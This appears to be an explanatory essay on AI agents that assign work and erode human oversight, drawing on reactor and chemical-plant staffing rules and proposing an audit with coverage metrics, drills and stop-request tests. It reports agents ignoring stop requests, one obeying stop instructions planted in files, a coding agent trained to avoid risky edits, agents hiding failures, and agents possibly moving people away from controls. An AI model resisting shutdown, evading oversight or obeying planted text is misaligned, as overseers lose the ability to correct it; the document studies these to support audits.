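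Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Companies train models partly on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and a company counts these approvals as successes, training will favour such plans. Supervisors then find it harder to exercise judgement, and use less of it when they approve later plans.

Invented numbers show when the loop would start. Suppose an agent can either point out a risky step or bury it in a vague summary. Careful readers approve the clear warning 50% of the time and the vague summary 20% of the time, because they want details. Hurried readers approve the warning 80% of the time and the summary always. If a share *q* of readers are careful, the approval rates are

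clear warning: 0.5*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.8 − 0.3*q*

vague summary: 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.8*q*

The two are equal when *q* is 0.4. Training on approvals rewards the clear warning if more than 40% of readers are careful, and the vague summary if fewer are. Rewarding the vague summary makes careful reading even harder.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not document a model that has gone through it. The closest evidence comes from Composer, a coding agent made by Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trained the agent on users' reactions and released new versions as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, and it was not penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring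 showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

Training on users' reactions can therefore make an agent ask for human attention more or less often, depending on what the company rewards. Here it led to more questions, whereas the loop would imply fewer obstacles to approval.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents change too quickly for people to catch up. The experimental evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues got better after seeing their mistakes. In that study, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects. This suggests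 that long use had not badly damaged their judgement, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

The evidence for fatigue among people who supervise agents is much better than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for lasting loss comes from older automation or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They recommend breaks, which can restore attention, as well as regular work without AI, because skill can be restored only through practice.

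Unlike others, Mitchell and colleagues don't expect clearer explanations and fuller logs to solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reading an explanation takes attention that is already running short, and the explanation may be wrong. The biology laboratory supports this view, since the plot of a fly's legs was useful because it replaced a long record with one thing to look at.

Another objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot reliably correct a model if its raters have stopped paying attention. Their reply applies less directly where companies train models on feedback from other AI systems, but people then provide even less of the correction.

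### Fewer approvals in better places

Anthropic concluded from its February figures that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. They should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that a person can review the related changes together.

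Anthropic's error rates allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous (an invented figure). A developer who has to review all 1,000 would, at the testers' rate, catch fewer than one of the five. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about eight commands. About half of those would be dangerous, so a developer who saw only those eight would have good reason to read each one.

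In auto mode, though, most of the eight would never reach him, because the agent usually looks for another way by itself. When repeated refusals bring him back, he may know little about how the agent got there. He is then much like a signaller who has to catch up on what the routing software has been doing.

Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough, since even the testers who had seen few prompts missed most of the dangerous commands. The content of the prompt also matters. Showing a plan lets the developer compare the agent's intentions with his own before it acts, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Another option is to ask only about irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the nearly one million actions that Anthropic sampled. However, some reversible mistakes could still go unnoticed until it was too late to reverse them.

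The benefit also depends on how people use the attention they save. At Alibaba, the supervisors used it for their other chats. An employer could instead fill the time between prompts with work elsewhere, and the one important prompt would then reach someone who was busy or far from the screen.

### Three explanations

An AI agent that assigns work could move people away from the points where they can intervene. This could happen as a by-product of efficiency, because the agent has learned to prefer easy approval, or because it is deliberately trying to avoid oversight.

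The by-product explanation has the most evidence. It requires only an objective that omits the value of having someone stand by, like the one that sent the panel operator into the field. The models that Collins and colleagues tested gave accuracy overwhelming weight when the stakes were high, and the simulated managers did better when they spent less time waiting for people. Companies have the same incentive. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it submitted about 25% more code changes. None of this research measured whether staff could still reach a control in time, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often AI agents leave people unable to intervene in practice.

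Composer shows that training an agent on people's reactions can change when it involves them. There is no comparable evidence about assigning work, but an agent trained on managers' approval of its rosters might learn to submit them to whichever manager was too busy to object. Such a learned preference should appear only after training on approvals and grow with more of that training. A scheduling program that has never learned from anyone's approval can still move operators away from the points where they can intervene, as a by-product of how it assigns work.

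As evidence of deliberate avoidance, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, but they give no case of an agent assigning work to people to escape those people's control.

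## How nuclear and chemical plants test control-room staffing

When an automated allocator moves people away from the controls, someone has to check whether those who remain can still act in time. Nuclear and chemical plants have established ways to check this. Nuclear regulators set minimum crew sizes and accept smaller crews after analysis and simulator trials. Chemical companies can work through a set of questions about a particular accident. Both methods assume that managers decide the staffing and seldom change it.

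### Who must be at a reactor's controls

In the United States, section 50.54 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations covers most power reactors. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator or senior operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Paragraph (m) sets the minimum crew for each shift. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, while two operating reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. Each fuelled reactor must also have its own licensed person at the controls.

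Paragraph (k) directly limits task allocation. A supervisor or a scheduling program may send spare operators anywhere on the site, but neither may send the last licensed operator away from the controls. The rule ensures that an operator has the access and authority to intervene, and the licence is evidence of skill, but it does less to ensure that the operator is aware of what is happening in the plant.

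The fixed numbers do not reflect how the control room works. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) summarises experiments at the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland and a simulator laboratory in Halden, Norway, that varied both crew size and control-room design. Crews dealt with five kinds of accident, including a total loss of feedwater and a ruptured steam generator tube. Larger crews seemed more effective with conventional displays, which left operators to piece the information together, because the extra person could gather readings and carry out tasks. An extra person seemed to add little when the displays were advanced.

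The same experiments found that advanced displays and plant features increased the crew's workload, especially in small crews. The researcher Angelia Sebok therefore advised plants to consider workload before cutting staff, although the experiments' other findings could support smaller crews in modern control rooms. An extra person who adds little to a crew's results in an hour-long trial may still provide spare capacity when the work is heavier than planned.

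### How NuScale justified a smaller crew

A company that wants fewer operators than paragraph (m) requires must ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption. NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* refers applicants to NUREG-1791, its guidance on such requests, and to NUREG-0711, its wider guidance on human factors reviews.

The applicant first describes how people will run the plant, then lists the functions that keep it safe and assigns each to people, automation or the physical design. For each function assigned to people, a *task analysis* sets out what the operator must notice, decide and do, and how long this takes. The applicant combines the tasks into jobs, proposes a crew, and has crews of that size work through demanding events in a simulator.

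In an invented example, an operator needs one minute to notice a reactor fault, four to diagnose it and three to correct it, and must finish within 12 minutes. She has four minutes to spare. If two reactors develop the fault at the same time and she must deal with them one after the other, she needs 16 minutes and finishes the second correction four minutes late. The applicant must then add an operator, automate part of the response, or show that the second reactor can wait.

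NuScale Power, an American reactor company, designed a plant where operators in one control room would run up to 12 small reactors. The table in paragraph (m) covers no more than three reactors, and putting one person at the controls of each would have required at least 12 people. NuScale argued that its reactors would shut down and cool themselves without operator action. It used task analysis to identify the heaviest workloads, then tested crews on them in a simulator of the control room, where evaluators assessed their performance, workload and situation awareness. The NRC accepted six licensed operators for 12 reactors in its design review, completed in 2020. In 2021 it approved a plan with three.

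Simulator trials are good at exposing a crew that is plainly too small or a screen that operators misread, but they are much weaker evidence that a crew will almost never fail. If each run has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of *n* successful runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A crew that fails 22% of the time would therefore still have a 5% chance of succeeding in twelve runs out of twelve. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The trials use deliberately hard events that would be rare in a real plant, so a high failure rate in the simulator would not mean frequent accidents. The crew also knows that something is about to go wrong, unlike an operator seven hours into an ordinary night shift.

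The strongest part of NuScale's case for three operators was the reactor design, because a crew that reacts late does less harm if the reactors can stay safe without operator action.

### What Part 53 allows

The NRC has since written this reasoning into its general rules. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, small or multi-reactor plants needed exemptions for unusual staffing under the older licensing routes, whereas Part 53 lets a company base the number of licensed operators on analysis. NRC (2026) announced the final rule on 25 March, and it took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. Companies can still use the older routes.

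Part 53 of the federal code separates plants that depend on people in an accident from those that do not. *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (eCFR) sets out the conditions for the second group. The plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action, and a risk assessment or similar study must confirm this. Its safety features must work despite any credible operator mistake, and equipment failures must not create a need for manual operation. The company may not count on important human actions as an extra layer of protection.

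eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires even plants that do not depend on people for safety to have enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to keep somebody responsible for the plant at all times. It sets no number of operators per reactor. The company can staff these plants with "generally licensed" operators, a new category. For plants that do depend on people, the staffing plan must show, with supporting human factors analyses, that the proposed crew is sufficient in every mode of operation.

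The design must also let operators start a shutdown immediately "from their location". If an operator works outside a traditional control room, the shutdown control has to be there too. In the invented case of the panel operator, this would have removed the ten-minute walk, but she would still have needed to know that something was wrong.

An operator who never needs to act faces the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. Part 53 deals with this by making the reactor's safety independent of her attention, so she is there in case the analysis is wrong. If it is, she may have to act without practice in a situation the analysis left out. The staffing plan must therefore describe how she can get help from an engineer when procedures and training do not cover the problem.

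Some rules limit what other duties an operator may have. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires a suitably licensed person to directly supervise workers loading or moving fuel in the core, and the company "must not assign other duties to this person" during that time. Reactors designed to refuel while running are exempt. Minimum crew rules ensure that someone is present, and this rule also protects the supervisor's attention by preventing an automated allocator from treating her as available for other tasks.

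Part 53 protects human intervention less when a plant automatically adjusts its output to match demand for electricity. K&L Gates notes that section 50.54 does not currently allow this. Part 53 allows it if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately block any instruction that would endanger the plant. A company could therefore have an operator on duty who cannot block the grid's instructions in time, as long as an automated system can.

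The NRC was still changing its reactor rules in late 2026. In October it issued a final rule amending Parts 50 and 53, but that rule concerns the use of earlier government reviews of reactor designs. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed revision of several parts of the regulations, does not include operator staffing among its major provisions. In September, gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the commission's proposed overhaul would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. A separate proposal, Part 57, would create a faster route for very small reactors. The NRC asked for comments on operating them remotely or autonomously, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

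### Trees and ladders for chemical plants

Chemical plants differ too much for one table of minimum crew sizes to cover them all. Some have several operators in one control room, and others have one person who works both in the control room and out on the plant. Around 2000, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was concerned that companies were cutting operators without checking whether those who remained could handle an emergency. It commissioned the consultancy Entec to develop a test, which Brabazon and Conlin published as Contract Research Report 348/2001.

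The test is meant to show when there are too few people, not to calculate the right number. A site that fails may add staff, redistribute tasks, change its procedures or improve its control equipment.

The first part is a physical assessment. A team that includes experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts chooses a set of accidents, including those with the worst consequences and those that create the most work. For each accident, the team specifies where everyone is at the start and works out how much time the staff have. It then goes through eight decision trees. The first three concern whether staff would detect the problem in time, and the other five concern whether they could diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state. The trees cover matters such as distractions, the reliability of radios and whether a colleague who is supposed to help might be busy elsewhere.

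The second part uses "ladders" to rate individual and organisational factors, including fatigue, training and the management of change. Each rung describes a practice, from the worst at the bottom to the best at the top, and a line separates acceptable practices from unacceptable ones. A site starts at the bottom and stops below the first rung it does not fully meet. A plant with excellent simulator exercises but no proper induction for new operators would get a low rating for training.

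Companies at an industry seminar wanted a total score. Brabazon and Conlin left one out because good results in one area could hide bad results in another.

One ladder covers whether operators are willing to act, which is missing from the five conditions for intervention. Assessors look at whether the cost of a shutdown influences operators, and whether operators feel they must ask a manager before starting one. At Brookdale, a similar question would have been whether managers expected to lose part of their bonus for adding staff.

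### A gas leak on the night shift

At one trial site, the operator of a batch process worked alone and sometimes went out into the plant. The main hazard was a release of toxic gas. The table shows how the first tree applies to a leak at this site. The times and the pager are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the control room continuously staffed? | No |
| Where does the operator go? | Out into the plant |
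| What is the longest he is away? | 25 minutes |
| Could the accident become unrecoverable sooner? | Yes, in 10 minutes |
| What if something detains him? | Nobody would know |
| How does he learn of an alarm while he is away? | By pager |
| Can the pager fail? | Yes |
| Is there a reliable back-up? | By day, perhaps a contractor who smells gas; at night, no |

The arrangement fails at night. A second pager on the same transmitter might not help, because one fault could disable both. The site could station another person in the control room, or fit an alarm that sounds in a permanently staffed office and make sure that someone there could stop the process.

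The assessors also considered a daytime case in which a contractor causes a leak, goes to the control room to report it and finds nobody there. Site rules required contractors to call security instead. The assessors asked two contractors what they would do, and both answered correctly. The site still decided to put a reminder in the control room and add the question to its weekly audits. The assessors found that the risk at night was unacceptable if the lone operator was incapacitated, and an earlier hazard study had found the same.

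After trying the method out, its developers changed one question to cover the operator's longest absence instead of the typical one. Under the revised question, the arrangement for the panel operator whose scheduling software sent her on 40-minute trips would fail even if she made only one trip a month, because a radio call would not bring her back in time. A low average absence would not change the result.

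### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol components. They pumped liquid into a tower for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. The tower overfilled, and liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited.

The "board operator", who controlled the unit from a console, was running two other process units at the same time. The US Chemical Safety Board's final report (2007) traced this workload to a 25% budget cut that the company ordered in 1999, after BP and Amoco merged. The refinery then eliminated one of two board operator posts, which left one person to handle a start-up, the most demanding part of the work, while running the other two units.

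The operator was at his console, so the questions about absence would not have revealed a problem. He had plenty of time to stop the feed but did not know that he needed to. The level instrument showed the liquid falling while the tower was filling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The flows into and out of the tower appeared on different screens, which made it harder to notice that they did not match.

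Several of the later trees fit these facts closely. Assessors would have asked what else the operator had to do, whether the information he needed was accessible and correct, and whether anyone who was supposed to help might be elsewhere. The supervisor with experience of the unit had left that morning because of a family emergency, and nobody equally qualified replaced him. A site falls below the acceptable line on the fatigue ladder unless it limits overtime and monitors each operator's hours. The board operator had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

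An assessment team in 2004 would have caught the misleading level reading only if it had chosen a start-up with a faulty instrument as one of its accident scenarios. The same crew might have passed a test with working instruments. A second board operator would have had more time to compare the flows, but could also have trusted the wrong reading.

Brabazon and Conlin had observed four years earlier that accident reports rarely named staffing as a cause. Investigators mentioned missed alarms and slow responses but tended not to question the number of people on duty. The Texas City investigators did, and traced it to a budget decision. A company that learns only from reports that ignore staffing could keep correcting operators' mistakes without asking why one person had so much to do.

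Staffing cuts outside the control room can also affect safety. In 1992, fires killed five employees at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, while workers were cleaning a vessel. According to HSE guidance on organisational change, inexperienced team leaders had organised the job after a reorganisation and reported to an overworked area manager. An assessment of the control room alone could easily have missed these problems, because both the cleaning job and the management shortage were outside it.

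### How well the tests predict performance

There is little direct evidence that plants that pass the chemical test handle emergencies better. Brabazon and Conlin reported trials at two companies. Each case study lasted four days and assessed only a sample of accidents with the trees. The trials showed that operators could use the method and found its results credible, but did not compare the ratings with timed drills or later accidents.

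Some of the findings matched those of other hazard studies and a company audit, which is mildly reassuring. But several methods may miss the same problems, especially if they rely on the same operators' descriptions of their work. The developers judged the method resistant to manipulation, while one participant at the industry seminar called it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". Some participants thought the ladders set the line for acceptable practice too high, and others thought it was too low.

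The answers about human reliability are likely to be the weakest. Assessors must judge whether an operator could feasibly respond in time, and Brabazon and Conlin warned them against overconfidence. They considered one failure in 1,000 exceptional performance on a complex task. A team that has never seen the accident can easily agree that a colleague would cope, and nothing in the tree will correct the team if it is wrong. Timing a practice run gives better evidence than asking the team, although people in a drill are usually expecting it.

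Industry and the regulator nevertheless adopted the method. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) applied it at an Australian gas plant where an explosion had killed two workers in 1998. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extended it to automated plant and equipment. HSE's *Human factors* page describes the original report as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. This adoption shows that people find the method useful, and it costs very little compared with a nuclear simulator. The evidence best supports using it to find specific gaps, such as the lone operator at night, and a pass is much weaker evidence that the staffing is safe.

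Nuclear trials provide better evidence because evaluators watch real crews perform. However, the trials cover few events, and their results can depend on whether the automation fails, as the dispute over automation in simulators showed.

### When the allocation changes every minute

Under the chemical method, a site planning a change assesses its current and proposed arrangements, then modifies the plan until the rating is at least as good as before. It checks again within six months. Anything that could alter the rating counts as a change, so in principle this includes every new assignment by a scheduling program.

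In practice, nobody could assess every staffing arrangement that a task-allocation program might produce. If the program can send each of four operators to any of five places, there are 5⁴, or 625, possible arrangements, and it might use a dozen of them in one morning. Brabazon and Conlin estimated that a group needs about 45 minutes to take one accident through the assessment's decision trees, so assessing all 625 arrangements would take about 470 hours for a single accident.

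Assessors can avoid most of this work by testing the worst arrangement. A plant that passes with the helper at the far end of the site should also pass when she is closer. This works only if the assessors know the worst arrangement the program can produce. They might assume that an outside operator is never more than two minutes away, because supervisors have always organised the shift that way. If a new program then sends him to a tank farm 15 minutes away when the unit is quiet, the assessment on file will still record a pass, even though the answer to one of its questions has changed from yes to no.

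A fixed minimum crew rule applies at every moment, so a company breaks it as soon as it sends the last operator away from the controls. But the rule counts licensed people without considering their other work. A task-allocation program could keep the full crew on site and still give everyone except the person at the controls a job that takes 20 minutes to make safe and leave. The company would be following the rule, but the operator at the controls would have no help when an accident began.

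The teamworking ladder in the chemical method counts support staff as acceptable only if they work in the same production area and helping the control room or field operators is a defined part of their job. If they work elsewhere and can come only when another process can spare them, the site falls below the acceptable level. A scheduling program that fills every idle minute would put most sites in that position, and could do so between assessments without anyone deciding to reduce staff.

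## Auditing an AI agent that assigns work

An AI agent that assigns work can keep rearranging people, so an auditor has to examine its decisions over whole shifts. Such an audit can combine methods from several fields. People have tried most of the parts separately, but nobody appears to have run the whole audit on one system.

| Step | Closest thing anyone has tried |
|---|---|
| List intervention points and deadlines | Staffing decision trees at chemical plants |
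| Log every allocation | Position logs at Washington National, until the tower dropped the requirement |
| Compute intervention coverage | Minimum crew rules at reactors, which require constant presence at the controls |
| Replay the same demand under a baseline allocator | Simulated grid worlds with an AI assistant |
| Run unannounced drills | Simulator trials with nuclear crews, who know a test is coming |
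| Measure the overseers' condition | Dangerous commands planted among a coding agent's permission prompts |

### Intervention points and deadlines

The auditor starts by listing every intervention point. In a plant, these are mostly valves, switches and screens. For AI agents, Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt the agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a demanding standard, under which operators must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point.

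Each intervention point *i* needs a deadline, *d*(*i*), which is the time between the first sign of trouble a person could notice and the last moment when intervening would still help. On the McCain, the deadline for the override button was roughly two minutes and fifty seconds.

The auditor should ask for evidence behind every deadline, because a longer deadline improves the results without changing where anyone works. The panel operator counted as out of reach of her stop control for 42.5% of her shift under a three-minute deadline, but would have counted as in reach for the whole shift under a ten-minute one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee an agent should not benefit from the output they approve, and the same reasoning applies to whoever sets the deadlines.

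Some actions finish too quickly for a person to intervene. An agent can delete a folder in less than a second, so a stop button is useless once the deletion has begun. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent that asks a person only after an irreversible action notifies them without giving them control. For such actions, the intervention point must be an approval or an automatic block before the action.

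### The allocation log

The log should record the time, person, task, place and reason for every allocation. It should also record when posts are merged, even if nobody moves. Investigators could not establish why posts were merged at Washington National because the merger was not logged.

Requests that the agent did not send are harder to log. Whenever the agent could have asked a person but carried on, the software around it should record that choice and the facts available at the time. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent did not point out to its user during a long task, and whether they can locate evidence that the user can check.

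An auditor can review a random sample of the cases in which an agent carried on without asking, since there are too many to read in full. Suppose there were 10,000 such cases in a month, and specialists judge that the agent should have asked in 6 of the 200 sampled. That suggests it should have asked in about 300 cases that month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 640. The estimate is imprecise, but it is strong evidence that the agent missed more than a handful.

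The audit record should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions. Passi and Singh think that an agent's explanation of why it acted is a poor substitute for this record, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking the agent's summaries against the raw log. Passi and Singh also advise organisations to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so that they do not have to rely on the vendor's goodwill after an incident.

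### Calculating intervention coverage

To calculate the share of time in which somebody could intervene, the auditor needs three quantities for each person *p* at each time *t*:

- *R*, the minutes she would need to reach and operate point *i* from where she is, including the time to make her current job safe
- *L*, the minutes since she last received current information about the process
- *w*, the age at which that information becomes too old to be useful

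She covers the point if she is authorised to use it, *R* ≤ *d*(*i*) and *L* ≤ *w*. Let *c*(*i*, *t*) be 1 if at least one person covers point *i* in minute *t*, and 0 if nobody does. Coverage over a shift of *T* minutes is then

*C*(*i*) = Σ *c*(*i*, *t*) ÷ *T*

In a hypothetical example, a control room has a stop control with a three-minute deadline, and two authorised operators work a 480-minute shift. Under the supervisors' old rule, the baseline, one of them stays close to the control for all but ten minutes. An AI agent then takes over the roster and sends both into the field at overlapping times. For another part of the shift, the only operator within reach is in a storeroom next door and has had no update on the process for more than 15 minutes.

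| | Baseline | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised operators on shift | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes with somebody able to reach the control in time | 470 (98%) | 390 (81%) |
| Minutes with somebody in reach and recently informed | 450 (94%) | 300 (63%) |

A manager who checked only the list of authorised staff would see no change. The two lower rows also call for different remedies. A display in the storeroom might restore most of the 90 minutes lost to old information under the agent's roster, but only a different roster would restore the 90 minutes lost because nobody is in reach.

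Recent information is only a rough measure of awareness, because an operator can look at a screen without taking it in. The calculation also treats every minute as equally dangerous. Suppose operators are three times as likely to need the stop control during a 60-minute start-up as during the rest of the shift, and nobody is within reach of the control during that hour. If each start-up minute is counted three times, the start-up counts as 180 minutes and the whole shift as 600. Adding the other 30 uncovered minutes brings the uncovered total to 210, so coverage falls from 81% to 65%.

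One operator may also be the only person covering two stop controls. Each control is fully covered when checked separately, but if they are in different rooms, she cannot handle a fault that requires both. The auditor should count each person only once across controls that might be needed together.

### Replaying the same demand

Coverage of 81% may not be the agent's fault, because the old roster may have been no better. To check, the auditor gives the same jobs, staff and absences to a baseline allocator and compares the results. In the example, the agent lowered coverage by about 17 percentage points.

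Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, made this kind of comparison in small simulated grid worlds. An AI assistant helped one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursued her own goals nearby. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much information her actions carry about what happens next. If she chooses at random between two doors that lead to different rooms, her choice carries one bit. If the assistant blocks her way with a box so that she ends up in the same place whichever door she picks, her choice carries no information.

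They defined the harm as

*D* = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − her empowerment with the trained assistant

and found that *D* was positive in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant was trying only to increase the user's empowerment, so the bystander's loss was a by-product. The panel operator is in a similar position when she is ten minutes away, since nothing she does in the next three minutes affects the process.

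Yang and colleagues also proved a condition under which the bystander is certain to lose empowerment, even if each harmful choice is small. Suppose the trained assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense ten more times than the reference assistant does, and each of these choices reduces her empowerment by at least 2 units. If its other choices restore at most 15 units in total, she loses at least 5 overall.

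The simulated people did not adapt to the assistant as real operators would, so the percentages don't measure how often workplaces have this problem. An assistant that acts at random can serve as the baseline in a grid world, but a plant should use a realistic one, either its previous rule or a simple rule such as "send the nearest free person".

A replay can mislead if the allocator affected the demand. In London in 1992, patients rang again when their ambulances did not come, so the recorded calls included some that the dispatch program had caused. Replaying them all would make the baseline look busier than it would have been. The auditor can remove repeat calls or simulate how callers respond to delay.

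### What coverage costs

In the grid worlds, the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. That suggests changing what the allocator optimises, for example by telling it to complete as many jobs as possible subject to *C*(*i*) ≥ a chosen minimum. Continuing the invented example, and counting only whether someone is in reach:

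| Allocator | Covered minutes | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no minimum | 390 (81%) | 40 |
| Agent with a 90% minimum | 432 (90%) | 39 |
| Agent with a 98% minimum | 470 (98%) | 35 |
| Baseline | 470 (98%) | 32 |

The first 42 minutes of extra coverage reduce the total by only one job, because the agent can stagger the two operators' trips. The next 38 minutes reduce it by four more, because the agent then has to cancel trips. The unconstrained agent gained eight jobs over the baseline, 40 compared with 32. Five of those depended on leaving the stop control unattended, and three came from better planning. A manager who compared only the two totals would attribute all eight to better planning.

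A minimum for the whole shift still allows one long gap at a dangerous time. The site could set a minimum for each hour, or forbid gaps during start-ups. It should also count only recently informed people toward the minimum, because otherwise the allocator could meet it without keeping anyone informed.

### Unannounced drills

The coverage figure will be wrong if a door is locked, a radio fails or a walk takes longer than estimated from the map. A drill can check for these problems by sending a test signal at a random time and requiring somebody to reach the control and press an acknowledgement key that leaves the process running. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect the problem, how well and quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental load is and whether the system recovers.

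A few drills are enough to find large gaps in coverage, but like simulator trials, they cannot show that coverage is nearly complete. If coverage is 81%, the chance that fifteen drills at random times all succeed is 0.81¹⁵, or about 4%. At the baseline's 98%, the chance is about 73%.

If an AI agent runs the process, the auditor must also test whether the agent stops when someone tells it to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the operator.

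The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded with real developers. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time, while Fable 5 always complied. Models sometimes misread the request. For example, Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most of the failures on the two sets of prepared tasks, the model issued its next command without refusing the request. A drill should therefore check whether the agent's activity stops rather than what it replies.

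Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Some caution about unsigned requests is reasonable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 false stop requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in files it read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, so that stopping does not depend on the agent's judgement. It also makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing the agent's changes when necessary, because halting the agent does not undo them.

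These tests begin after a person has sent the stop request, so an agent could pass every one and still assign work in a way that leaves nobody in a position to send one.

### The condition of the overseers

An operator who reaches the control in time may still be too tired or too trusting to use it well. Researchers have several ways to measure fatigue and trust, but each can give misleading results.

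| Measure | What the auditor records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness probe | Answers to short questions about the current state of the process | The question interrupts the work and draws attention to the answer |
| Review time | Time spent on each approval, compared with how complex the action is | Familiar cases take less time, and an open window does not prove that anyone is reading |
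| Override rate | How often the person rejects or changes the agent's proposals | It falls when the agent improves as well as when the person stops checking |
| Planted error | The share of deliberate mistakes that the person catches | People who expect planted errors may be more alert than usual |

Awareness probes come from human factors experiments, such as the one in which former controllers answered questions about the traffic. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the other three in a position paper but don't test them in a trial. They also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

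The measures are more useful together. When review times and override rates both fall, the agent has probably improved if people still catch planted errors, but people are probably paying less attention if they catch fewer. Planted errors are therefore the most informative of the four measures, provided that the software blocks the planted action even if someone approves it.

Planted errors are much less reliable for judging individuals than for judging teams. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors in the long run would catch three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time, and her manager might wrongly conclude that she had become careless. With 100 errors spread across a team of 20, the standard error is only four percentage points, and the result can be reported without identifying anyone.

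Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. That reuse would also make the monitoring less accurate, because supervisors whose bonus depended on review time could leave approvals open while they did something else, and those assessed on override rates could reject harmless proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If employers use the results only for these purposes, supervisors have less reason to distort them.

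### By-product or systematic tendency

If coverage falls, the auditor still has to find out why. One of the three explanations is that the agent moves people away as a by-product of efficiency. Unlike the other two, this explanation doesn't require the agent to be sensitive to human control, so an experiment can separate it from them.

The auditor prepares two versions of the same simulated shift, with identical jobs, distances, skills and staff. In one version, the operator's panel can stop the agent's work. In the other, the panel only displays information. The auditor runs both versions many times and calculates

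Δ = share of runs in which the agent sends her away when she could intervene − the same share when she could not

If the shares are 61% and 60%, the agent is probably moving her for reasons unrelated to the stop control. If they are 75% and 60%, it tends to move people who could stop it. The auditor would need about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference, which is practical in a simulation but not in a working plant.

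Even a clear difference may arise simply because a person who can stop the work may delay it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal. The auditor can test whether delay explains the difference by repeating the experiment with a score that ignores time lost to interruptions. If the difference disappears, the agent was saving time. If it remains, the auditor can compare versions of the agent from before and after training on managers' approval to see whether that training produced it. Neither result would prove that the agent was deliberately avoiding oversight.

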